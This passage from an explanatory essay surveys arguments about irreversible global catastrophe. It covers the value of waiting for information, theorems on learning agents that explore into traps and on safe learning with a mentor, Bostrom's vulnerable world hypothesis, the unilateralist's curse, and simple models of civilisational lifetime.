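| Act now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 9 | −100 | 3.55 |

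Waiting to learn the truth is nearly twice as good as acting now, even though acting now has a positive expected value. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 5 and gives up an expected gain of only 0.95. It would still be better if the delay halved the gain.

The last row shows that the benefit comes entirely from the information. If the danger depends on real chance, like a coin not yet tossed, study cannot reveal the outcome. The choice is then whether to take the gamble, and delay only makes the gamble worse.

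Another reason for caution is that planners who pick the project with the highest estimated value tend to have overestimated it, a problem known as the *optimiser's curse*. If a hundred projects are all worth nothing and each estimate is off by a random error of typical size 1, the best-looking project will on average appear to be worth about 2.5. A project can also rank first because its planners missed something terrible about it. Sensible planners therefore distrust attractive estimates, especially when a mistake would be permanent.

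### What foresight needs

Waiting helps only if people can detect the danger without setting it off. In the example above, a test for the danger doesn't have to be very good to justify waiting. Suppose it never raises a false alarm and the project goes ahead if it finds nothing. Waiting for the result is then better than acting now as long as the test catches at least 19 percent of real dangers.

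Traps require a much more accurate test. If the possible loss is 1,000,000 instead of 100, going ahead after the test finds no danger is worthwhile only if the test misses fewer than about one danger in 5,800. Without such a test, the right decision is to abandon the project, even though it is 95 percent likely to be safe. People sometimes have evidence this strong, for instance when well-established physics rules out a disaster, but they are unlikely to have it for a new form of government or a new kind of organism.

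There may also be no clue to prompt a test. As Nielsen points out, the idea behind the Hiroshima bomb sounds absurd to anyone who has never heard of nuclear weapons. Somebody destroys a city by bringing together, in the right way, two inert pieces of material that are each small enough for one person to carry. This is plausible only to people who know a great deal of physics, and a few decades before the bomb almost nobody had suspected it. In giving so little warning, the bomb is more like the gas in the valley than the lava.

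It is hard to test the whole view against the historical record, partly because a disaster that people prevented can look just like one that was never going to happen. Writing about superintelligent AI, Nielsen observes that any sufficiently strong argument that it threatens human existence will probably change what people do and so help to avert the threat. The same is true of other dangers. The clearest warning would also be a detailed account of how to cause the catastrophe, which people are wisely reluctant to write or share. For both reasons, foresight may have done more for humanity than anyone can demonstrate, though its defenders would have to say the same if it had done very little.

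Waiting also has dangers. Deutsch calls the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe "blind pessimism", and objects that a society which stops creating knowledge will eventually meet a problem it cannot solve. To include this objection in the example, suppose the project would also protect against a separate disaster, which would cause a loss of 100 if it struck during the delay. Waiting to learn the truth is still the better choice unless the chance of that disaster is above about 4 percent. This makes a strong case for short delays that would answer a definite question, and a weaker case for indefinite ones. All these calculations assume that one party makes the decision. If several parties could go ahead, the delay protects nobody unless they all wait.

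## The view that a thorough explorer is eventually caught

Kosoy's critic doubted that an asymptotically optimal learner could have a decent chance of avoiding very bad outcomes. Two years later, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved something close to this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They work on artificial learners, but their theorem covers anything that acts, observes the results and rules out no possible world in advance. Under one further assumption, such a learner is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated.

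### What asymptotic optimality demands

In this setting, the learner takes an action each round and gets an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The world never restarts. It can be any *computable* world, meaning that a program could calculate the probabilities of what happens next to any desired accuracy. One such world gives a reward of 1 when the learner correctly says whether the current round's number is prime or composite, and 0 otherwise.

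Let *h* be everything that has happened so far. Write V(*h*) for the average reward the learner can expect from now on, with later rounds counting for less, and V\*(*h*) for the most that any policy could expect after the same history. The learner is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable world and with probability 1,

V\*(*h*) − V(*h*) → 0

as the rounds go by. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the gap, averaged over all rounds so far, goes to 0.

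Suppose a slot machine has two levers, one paying out two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. The strong standard requires the chance of pulling the worse lever to approach zero. Under the weak standard, a learner can keep pulling it on square-numbered rounds (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). That makes 100 bad pulls in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million, so their share falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

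Both standards compare the learner with the best policy from its current position, so a trapped learner counts as optimal. No policy can help the woman who ate the mushroom, so V\* and V are both 0 and she meets the strong standard perfectly. Regret includes every lunch she has missed since her first day in town. Asymptotic optimality is therefore much easier to achieve than sublinear regret. Researchers already knew that learners designed for sublinear regret in worlds without traps fall into traps in worlds that have them. The new result is that even the easier standard leads learners into traps.

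### The theorem

The further assumption, called *No Heaven*, is that no course of action in the real world brings nearly perfect rewards from some point on. Perfect rewards can still occur, even infinitely often, as long as they don't fill nearly all of the future the learner cares about.

An event stays *accessible* if the learner keeps meeting some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would have at least a fixed chance of causing the event. For somebody who walks along a cliff every day, falling off it stays accessible. By the theorem, if No Heaven holds, a strongly asymptotically optimal learner will with probability 1 see every event either happen or become inaccessible. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal learners, because it covers only situations that keep making up some minimum share of all rounds.

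One such event is the learner's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, since the theorem holds for any definition. They call a learner that can no longer reach destruction *incapacitated*, because almost anyone who can act in the real world can destroy themselves, even with just a pen.

"Incapacitated" suits a person better than a species. If a civilisation had spread so widely that no plan could end it, extinction would be inaccessible, yet it would have lost nothing. Small groups are already in roughly this position in Kosoy's forgiving world. The theorem is therefore compatible with her hypothesis, because it concerns what happens to a thorough explorer if destruction stays within reach.

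### Why the learner must try everything

The main step in the proof is to show that the learner never permanently gives up on any plan. Suppose it passes a red lever every day and has pulled it four times, each time with an unpleasant result. We might expect it to stop, but it can't:

1. Suppose the learner never pulls the lever a fifth time.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one exactly, except that a fifth pull would bring perfect rewards forever. This world is computable too, since a program only has to imitate the real world and count the pulls.
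3. Without a fifth pull, the learner sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, the best policy has a value of 1 every time the learner passes the lever. By No Heaven, the learner's own value eventually stays below 1 by some margin, so the gap never closes.
5. The learner is then not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts what we assumed about it. So it must pull the lever a fifth time, and by the same argument a sixth, and so on without end.

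Longer plans need an extra argument, because a learner that gives less weight to later rewards may not pursue a heaven twenty steps away. The proof handles this one step at a time. If the learner takes the first step of a two-step plan infinitely often, then it is infinitely often in a position where heaven is again only one step away.

As long as destruction is accessible, the learner keeps trying some plan that has a chance ε of destroying the learner. Its chance of surviving *n* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, that is 37 percent after a million attempts and about 1 in 22,000 after ten million. Because the attempts never stop, the learner's chance of survival goes to zero.

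One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out all the time, but he thought it unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to jump.

However, the theorem does not specify when the learner will be caught. The proof allows the learner to pull the lever only in year 1, year 10, year 100 and so on. After a billion years it would have pulled the lever ten times, and if each pull had a one-in-a-million chance of killing it, it would almost certainly still be alive. "Eventually" could easily mean long after the sun has burned out. The result is more worrying when the dangers are large or the attempts frequent, but the theorem alone does not establish whether they are.

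### The assumption that hides the problem

Much of the research on learning by reward assumes that the world is *ergodic*, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other if it follows a suitable policy. Under this assumption, the learner can recover from any mistake, so any harm from trying everything is temporary.

Simplifying assumptions are normal in science, and Cohen and colleagues grant that assuming every mistake can be repaired has produced useful designs. But they argue that this assumption fails unusually badly. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, while one designed as if every mistake were repairable may fail catastrophically in the real world, because its designers left out the possibility of catastrophe. Kosoy similarly observes that algorithms with guarantees across a wide enough range of worlds have a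 random exploration phase and eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, a learner that walks past an open well each day, acts at random 1 percent of the time, and falls in on one in ten of those occasions has a 31 percent chance of falling in within a year.

Kosoy's hypothesis is, in effect, that the world is nearly ergodic for humanity as a whole, though plainly not for any individual.

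### Learners that stop exploring

A learner can avoid the theorem's conclusion by maximising expected value under fixed beliefs, as Kosoy's critic suggested. Such a learner may decide at some point that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of ½. The other either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The learner initially assigns a 50 percent probability to the second action always giving 0 and 25 percent to it giving 1 from the start, and spreads the remaining 25 percent over later starting rounds. Each round's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous round's.

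Trying the uncertain action in the first round has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the learner should explore early. But suppose it tries again in round 100 and gets nothing. It is now 99 percent sure that the action never pays, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so it stops for good. If the action starts paying in round 150, the learner will never find out, and will collect half of what it could have had from then on.

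This seems a reasonable sacrifice for staying alive, but its size depends heavily on the learner's initial beliefs. In the extreme case, which Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia", the learner never lifts its left arm for fear of Hell. Suppose keeping still is worth 0.5, lifting the arm is worth 0.6 if it is harmless, and Hell is worth 0. Lifting is worthwhile only if the learner thinks the chance of Hell is below one in six. A learner that starts at 15 percent lifts its arm and, if nothing terrible happens, is better off from then on. A learner that starts at 18 percent, almost the same belief, keeps still and so never gets the evidence that would change its estimate.

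Fixed beliefs do not guarantee safety either. If lifting the arm really did lead to Hell, the learner at 15 percent would be there.

### Learners with a mentor

A learner can do better if someone else explores on its behalf. Cohen and colleagues designed a learner called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It has beliefs about both the world and the mentor's policy, and it is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor for a while. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its chance of deferring therefore goes to 0. In the long run, it can accurately predict the results of following the mentor and of following its own plans. If its own plans were worse, its predictions would show this and it would change them, so it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

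Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid. Some squares gave 1 point three-quarters of the time, and others were traps that took away 30 points every round from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over twenty runs, Mentee scored better on average than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. Since the mentor had been told where the traps were, the experiment mainly shows that Mentee can make good use of a safe but aimless guide.

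Another weakness of Mentee's guarantee is that it would hold even if Mentee were already in a trap. The guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position, and in a trap the mentor could do no better. Only Mentee's exploration is safe, so Mentee could still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief.

Kosoy's delegative learner, described earlier, closes this loophole because its regret counts from the beginning. It uses a form of posterior sampling, but before each action it checks every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If any of them implies that the mentor would never take that action, the learner lets the mentor choose instead. This is safe because any action that might be taken by a mentor that never enters traps is not a trap.

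The learner's total regret grows at most as the three-quarters power of how far ahead it plans. Planning 10,000 times further ahead multiplies the bound by 1,000, so the bound on the average loss per round falls to a tenth of its value. But Kosoy proves this only for a finite list of hypotheses, states and actions, and the bound gets worse as the list grows. Having a hundred times as many hypotheses makes the bound more than a thousand times as large.

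In real life, nobody meets the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore allow infinitely many situations. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances in each round. They first show that, in the worst case, a learner that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could avoid one with certainty.

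To see why, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one, and that learning which action is safe in one kind doesn't help with the others. Over a million rounds, the learner asks only 1,000 questions, so it has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in half of them. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

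The positive result assumes that if the learner copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. A doctor who knows what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can usually do the same for a 3.1 mm spot. The result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. The learner mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks for help when nothing sufficiently similar has come up before. As the number of rounds grows, both its total extra risk of catastrophe and the rate at which it asks for help go to zero.

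That paper left open whether a learner with only one life could also earn high rewards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it can. They compare the learner with its mentor from the same starting point, so a learner that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven is charged for every round that follows. Over *T* rounds, if it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

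T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

This is sublinear, but only barely when *n* is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula allows questions in about 3 percent of a million rounds if describing a situation takes one number, 53 percent if it takes ten and 93 percent if it takes a hundred.

The learner must also measure similarity perfectly, which is hard. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports an experiment with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the trained player ran past it to the right-hand wall. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. If a learner cannot tell that its situation is new, a good mentor is of little use.

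### Learning without a mentor

The result closest to humanity's position comes from *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), in which the learner has no mentor. Each round, the learner either does nothing, which scores 0 and teaches it nothing, or follows a policy that works in familiar situations. In an unfamiliar situation, following the policy may help or may do enormous harm.

The learner can still achieve sublinear regret if results get worse only gradually as situations become less familiar. It explores near the familiar point, rules out the areas that turn out badly and never goes beyond a certain distance. This method fails if results can suddenly get much worse, because the learner has no warning that it should turn back. The problem of the two buttons does not arise here because the learner can always safely do nothing.

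Popper gave much the same advice when he argued for piecemeal reform, and the theorem helps to explain when it works. But the learner in the theorem survives its errors. It may lose a great many points, but its errors don't affect the situations it meets later. A learner with a longer future can therefore risk exploring further out. A civilisation that risks extinction should instead be more cautious the longer its future could be, because it has more to lose.

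### What carries over to humanity

A civilisation does not have to be asymptotically optimal. People leave plenty of things untried, and they are right to ignore most of the worlds that the proof relies on. If the first four pulls of a lever brought only pain, someone who has learned some physics need not try a fifth in case it brings paradise. A learner that trusts the regularity of nature can abandon most plans after a few attempts, or without trying them at all. It is then no longer guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in irregular worlds, but humanity has no particular reason to think that it lives in one.

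A civilisation may still explore more thoroughly than any of its members would choose to. People disagree about what is dangerous, so something that nearly everyone has ruled out may appeal to somebody. Competition also encourages exploration, because those who refuse to try something can lose ground to those who try it and succeed. If each of a thousand rival groups has a 0.1 percent chance per year of trying a particular plan, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will try it in a given year.

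This pressure is more selective than the theorem. It pushes people towards whatever promises an advantage over their rivals, and a lever that has failed four times offers none. So competition probably won't make humanity try everything. But a plan can be both profitable and fatal, and competition doesn't protect against such plans. Unlike the lever, they may be fatal on the first attempt.

Individuals usually have mentors for the dangerous part of their education. Cohen and colleagues say that parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that she may break an arm but not her neck. By the time she leaves home, she should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Humanity had to learn to make that judgement without a mentor.

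One part of humanity can sometimes do the mentor's job for another. Villages that died from eating poisonous plants taught the rest what to avoid, but they were not mentors in the sense of these theorems. Such a mentor shows a safe action and never enters a trap. A village that has eaten a plant for generations comes closer to being one, because its neighbours can copy it without the risk of trying the plant first. The village need not be especially wise, since Kosoy's theorem allows for a mediocre mentor.

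Copying another village is safe only if that village is not already in a trap. If a plant kills people only after they have eaten it for thirty years, a village that has eaten it for ten will still seem safe to copy. And when people first try something whose harm would reach every valley, they have no unaffected village to learn from.

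## The view that one actor is enough

Kosoy's hypothesis depends on the claim that a small group can hardly lead everyone into a trap. New technology could make that claim false. One person or government could then trap everyone, and other people's good sense would do little to prevent it.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Humanity is good at pulling balls out but cannot put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A *black ball* would be a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it.

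Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet invented a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he credits luck rather than wise policy. Kosoy credits the structure of the world, where damage stays limited because most effects fade with distance and time. Both explanations fit the past, but if Kosoy's is right, the next invention is probably safe too. If humanity has merely been lucky, its record is much weaker evidence of that.

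Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. They require materials that are very hard to produce, but he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from common household items. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on the subject. In Bostrom's version, Szilard can't persuade them without explaining the danger, and he spreads the secret each time he explains it. Other physicists would soon discover it anyway.

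The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
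2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that civilisation is doomed. Bostrom proposes far stronger policing and global governance as a way out. A vulnerability can also close again, for example when somebody invents an affordable defence.

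Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity might recover from either, so a world can be vulnerable in this sense without containing a trap. Bostrom also describes a version in which the result is an existential catastrophe, but that is a stronger claim and needs more evidence.

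### Who has to act

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and one actor is not enough for all of them.

| Type | The danger | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and its users would go ahead even if they were well coordinated | Whoever uses it first |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes very easy | One small group, or many acting separately |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong reason to use their destructive power | One or a few, usually governments |
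| 2b | A great many people benefit from doing something slightly harmful | A large share of the population |

The household bomb is a Type 1 vulnerability, although one person with one bomb could not devastate civilisation. That would take hundreds of people, each destroying a city. Bostrom thinks this would happen because, for almost any act, a large enough population includes someone who will do it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing and impossible to deter, which means over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. One such person would be enough if a single act could spread harm everywhere.

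Making people less hostile would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to cause such destruction, might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Suppose a new technology would devastate civilisation if enough people were willing to use it, and the number needed could be anything from one to ten thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. Reducing the number of willing people from 8,000 to 4,000 helps only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, which has a probability of about 7.5 percent.

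In Type 2a the motives can be ordinary. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which whichever side attacked first would have survived almost unharmed. Each government would then have had reason to attack simply because it feared the other would. Even a few governments becoming more peaceful would help a great deal in this case.

Type 0 requires only a mistake. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, scientists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. Before an American test in 1954, others predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, but it reached 15. Bostrom considers it lucky that the error was in the later calculation.

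Bostrom's Type 2b is the exception, since no individual contribution matters much. His example is a version of global warming several times worse than the real one. Manheim extends Bostrom's idea to societies so complex that they become fragile, where the danger comes from failures interacting with one another.

### How good intentions go wrong

In 1859 a wealthy Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. He reportedly expected them to provide some hunting and do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

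Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this as an example of what they call the *unilateralist's curse*, the general problem that when each of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, somebody will take it too often.

Suppose *N* people could each start a project whose true value to the world is *V*. None of them knows *V*. Each makes an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *V* is negative, a person makes the wrong decision when the error is larger than −*V*. Call the chance of this *p*. The chance that everybody refrains is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one person goes ahead is

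1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 1 occurs about 16 percent of the time.

| People able to act | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

If five people instead hold a majority vote, they go ahead only about 3 percent of the time. Nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or biased, and people underestimate the project as often as they overestimate it. They go ahead more often without a vote because the most optimistic person then decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the *winner's curse*, in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

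### When the curse reaches traps

A trap's hugely negative value makes the curse weaker in the model, because people are less likely to mistake a terrible project for a good one. If the true value is −5 and the errors stay the same size, the chance that at least one of twenty people goes ahead is only about 1 in 170,000. But this chance depends on how bad the project is compared with the size of the errors. If both are a hundred times larger than in the first example, the chance for twenty people is 97 percent again. The curse is therefore a much stronger reason to fear traps that look attractive to sensible people, such as Bostrom's Type 0, than to fear obvious ones.

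The model also assumes that the errors are independent, but people read the same textbooks and often make the same mistakes. Suppose half the variance of each error comes from a source they all share. The chance that at least one of twenty people goes ahead then falls from 97 to about 65 percent, and for five people it falls from 58 to about 41 percent. But a majority vote of five now gives the wrong decision about 11 percent of the time, up from 3 percent, because people who share a mistake vote the same way.

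Bostrom and colleagues mention an opposing effect. People who think a project is bad may never acquire the means to carry it out, so those able to act may be more optimistic about it than average.

The curse is milder when others can stop or repair the damage, although they may waste resources or end up in a harmful struggle with the people who want to continue. Suppose they defeat nine attempts out of ten. With twenty people able to act, the chance that at least one harmful attempt succeeds falls from 97 to 27 percent. With two hundred people, it rises back to 96 percent. A good defence can make up for many potential mistakes, but it has to improve as more people become able to act.

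### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for people in this situation who want to serve the common good. Under this principle, each person should become reluctant enough to act alone that the curse would be expected to disappear if everyone did the same.

The most obvious remedy is to talk. If the five people in the example pool their estimates and act on the average, they start the bad project only about 1 percent of the time. But discussion takes time, the people involved may not know about each other, and sharing the information is sometimes dangerous. They may also disagree even after hearing all the evidence.

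A person can correct for the curse without talking to anyone by asking what the project is probably worth if everybody else has looked at it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues work out how cautious to be when the true values of projects are spread around zero as widely as the errors in people's estimates. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. For four people and a project worth −1, using this threshold reduces the chance that someone goes ahead from 50 to 9 percent. A project worth +1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time.

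Few people could make this calculation in real life. They can instead keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the curse, though it would not protect against that person's errors. More sensible options are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how one would turn out. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause a new kind of genetic research until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

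These rules work less well between countries. If each scientist obeys national law, the country with the most favourable view of a project will probably allow it. A country might also vote while planning to go ahead whatever the result.

A more basic objection is that much progress seems to have come from people who refused to conform. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it was wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones. Perhaps the imaginary vote should also have included outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. And if people in the past were too deferential to authority, the curse could have helped by pushing them towards the right amount of independence.

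That last reply is reasonable, but it means the principle is good advice only where people are not already too timid. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists are less timid now than they were before the Enlightenment. The case for conformity is stronger when the harm would be irreversible, since a group that wrongly rejects a good idea can often try it later.

### When anyone can say no

A similar curse applies when any one actor can block a project. In Norse myth, the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he stays dead. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto most resolutions. In the model, if a project is worth +1 and all five people must approve it, at least one wrongly blocks it 58 percent of the time.

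The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analyse the choice between these two errors. In a *polyarchy*, two firms consider projects separately, and a project goes ahead if either firm accepts it. In a *hierarchy*, a project must pass one bureau and then a second. If each firm or bureau accepts a given project with probability *p*, the polyarchy accepts it with probability 2*p* − *p*² and the hierarchy with *p*². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

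Suppose there are 99 good projects, each worth 1, and one bad project. Each firm or bureau judges any project correctly 84 percent of the time, as in the earlier example.

| | Good projects accepted | Chance of accepting the bad one | Expected total if it loses 10 | Expected total if it loses 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyarchy | 97% | 29% | 94 | −196 |
| Hierarchy | 71% | 3% | 70 | 45 |

The polyarchy does better than the hierarchy unless the worst mistake is severe. If the bad project loses 1,000,000, the hierarchy needs six bureaus in a row, rather than two, for the expected total to be positive, and together the six reject nearly two-thirds of the good projects. This also assumes that the bureaus make independent errors, which is unlikely if they all rely on the same experts.

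Sah and Stiglitz compared economic systems, and their results give no general reason to prefer central control. Most projects can't destroy a civilisation, and requiring everyone's approval for them would be very expensive. There are also intermediate arrangements. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how much agreement a committee should require, and *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* concludes that a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is usually inefficient.

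### Many people, each with a small chance

Neither votes nor discussion will stop somebody who wants to cause a disaster. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) estimates the danger using two numbers. *E* is the number of people, groups or governments able to end civilisation, and *P* is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. It includes accidents and stupidity as well as malice. If they act independently and the first act ends civilisation, the chance of surviving *y* years is

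(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*)

The average lifetime of a civilisation is then less than 1/(*E* × *P*) years, and it has an even chance of lasting about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. If a million people (*E*) each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year (*P*) of ending their civilisation, these figures are 1,000 and 700 years. After 56,000 years, only about one civilisation in 10²⁴ would remain.

*E* includes only actors who can carry out the whole plan. Sotos puts it at only about 2 for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, but worries that biotechnology could make it far larger. As a rough guide, he found that almost 180,000 people had written at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years, though he says the number engineering organisms is certainly far smaller. If *E* reached 10,000 and *P* were one in ten million, civilisation would have a 1 percent chance of ending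 within about ten years. But *P* is little more than a guess, and the predicted lifetime depends on it as much as on *E*.

Assuming that the first attack ends civilisation also makes a great difference to the result. Sotos generalised a 2013 model by Cooper in which each attack kills about half the population. Cooper's model has ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of attacking each year, so attacks initially occur at a rate of a thousand a year. Yet the population takes 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000, presumably because each attack leaves fewer people to carry out another. Life in this model would be horrible, but the population survives much longer than Sotos's formula would suggest.

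Sotos points out that a civilisation does worse if its members differ widely around the same average *P*, since one person who is certain to act is enough to end it. Uncertainty about the overall danger, however, raises the estimated chance of survival. Suppose *E* × *P* is equally likely to be zero or 0.002. Its average is 0.001, as in the example with a million people. If we treat that average as the true danger, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. If we include both possibilities, it is about 50 percent. A high average danger therefore does not mean that nearly every civilisation must die soon, unless we are confident that the danger is real.

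The danger can also change over time. Suppose *E* × *P* starts at 0.001. If it stays there, civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 700 years. If it grows by 1 percent a year, that period drops to about 210 years. If it shrinks by 1 percent a year, civilisation has a 90 percent chance of never being destroyed this way. So the long-term result depends mainly on whether protection improves faster than the ability to do harm spreads.

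Sotos doubts that defences will keep up. An attacker whose method is blocked can switch to another. If there were a million possible methods and each took a year to counter, people would be vulnerable for a million years. A defence must also be ready in time, and somebody must decide to use it. He allows that some defences may be impossible in principle. These are good reasons not to assume that defence will succeed, but they don't establish that it will fail, since a general defence that worked against many methods at once would spare people from countering them one by one.

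Sotos also suggests that short lifetimes could explain the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. This would indirectly support the model, but the silence could have other explanations. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about how often intelligent life appears, the lack of contact limits the typical lifespan to about 5,000 years. If intelligent life is rarer, civilisations could last longer and we would still see none.

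### Recipes for ruin

The argument about malice depends on many people one day having the means to cause a catastrophe. Nielsen calls such means *recipes for ruin*, which are simple, inexpensive instructions that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He says that nobody knows of one today. He expects people to discover some eventually if science continues under present institutions, but he presents this as an opinion, not a demonstrated result. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the main danger of superintelligent AI is that it would give people more power and lower the barriers to dangerous technology.

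*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) describes an imaginary planet where such a recipe exists but nobody suspects it. The air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and the sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. With a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, one of them could set the sand alight. Magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire would keep spreading. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry, but the example illustrates how a long safe history could end as soon as somebody understood enough to start the fire.

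Kosoy's argument from evolution is little reassurance here, since life's resilience to blind mutation may not extend to deliberate design. Nielsen gives a reason to doubt such arguments. Even over billions of years, chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the subject can search directly for the dangerous ones.

Nielsen calls the rival view the *Friendly World Hypothesis*. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if it remains in the semi-anarchic condition. Many possibilities lie between the two hypotheses. A technology with a 30 percent chance of ending civilisation would fit neither very well, but it would still be a strong reason to worry.

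Nielsen also sets out a case for optimism. Over the past four centuries, individuals have gained much more power, yet violence between people has gradually declined and life has become safer. One common explanation is that cooperation, empathy and institutions have improved faster than the dangers have grown. If so, people's capacity to cause harm may have grown in principle but not much in practice. However, this trend mostly concerns ordinary violence, and we can infer little from a fall in murders about how much damage the rarest and most determined person could do.

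The urn does not settle the matter either, because Bostrom assumes that it contains a black ball. He says that his paper is not mainly an attempt to prove that the ball exists, and he considers the question open, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that there isn't one. The danger of a technology also depends on what surrounds it, unlike the colour of a ball. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building regulations, and a disease that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is immune. Some recipes might be what Nielsen calls "dominant", meaning that they are extremely hard to defend against, no matter what else people have invented. For the rest, the same invention could be black if it came before its defence and grey if it came after.

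## The view that a few could seize control and keep it

A recipe for ruin kills people, but a small group might also trap humanity while leaving nearly everyone alive, by taking control of the world and making sure nobody can ever take it back. *Lock-in* is the general name for a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that persists because it prevents its own replacement.

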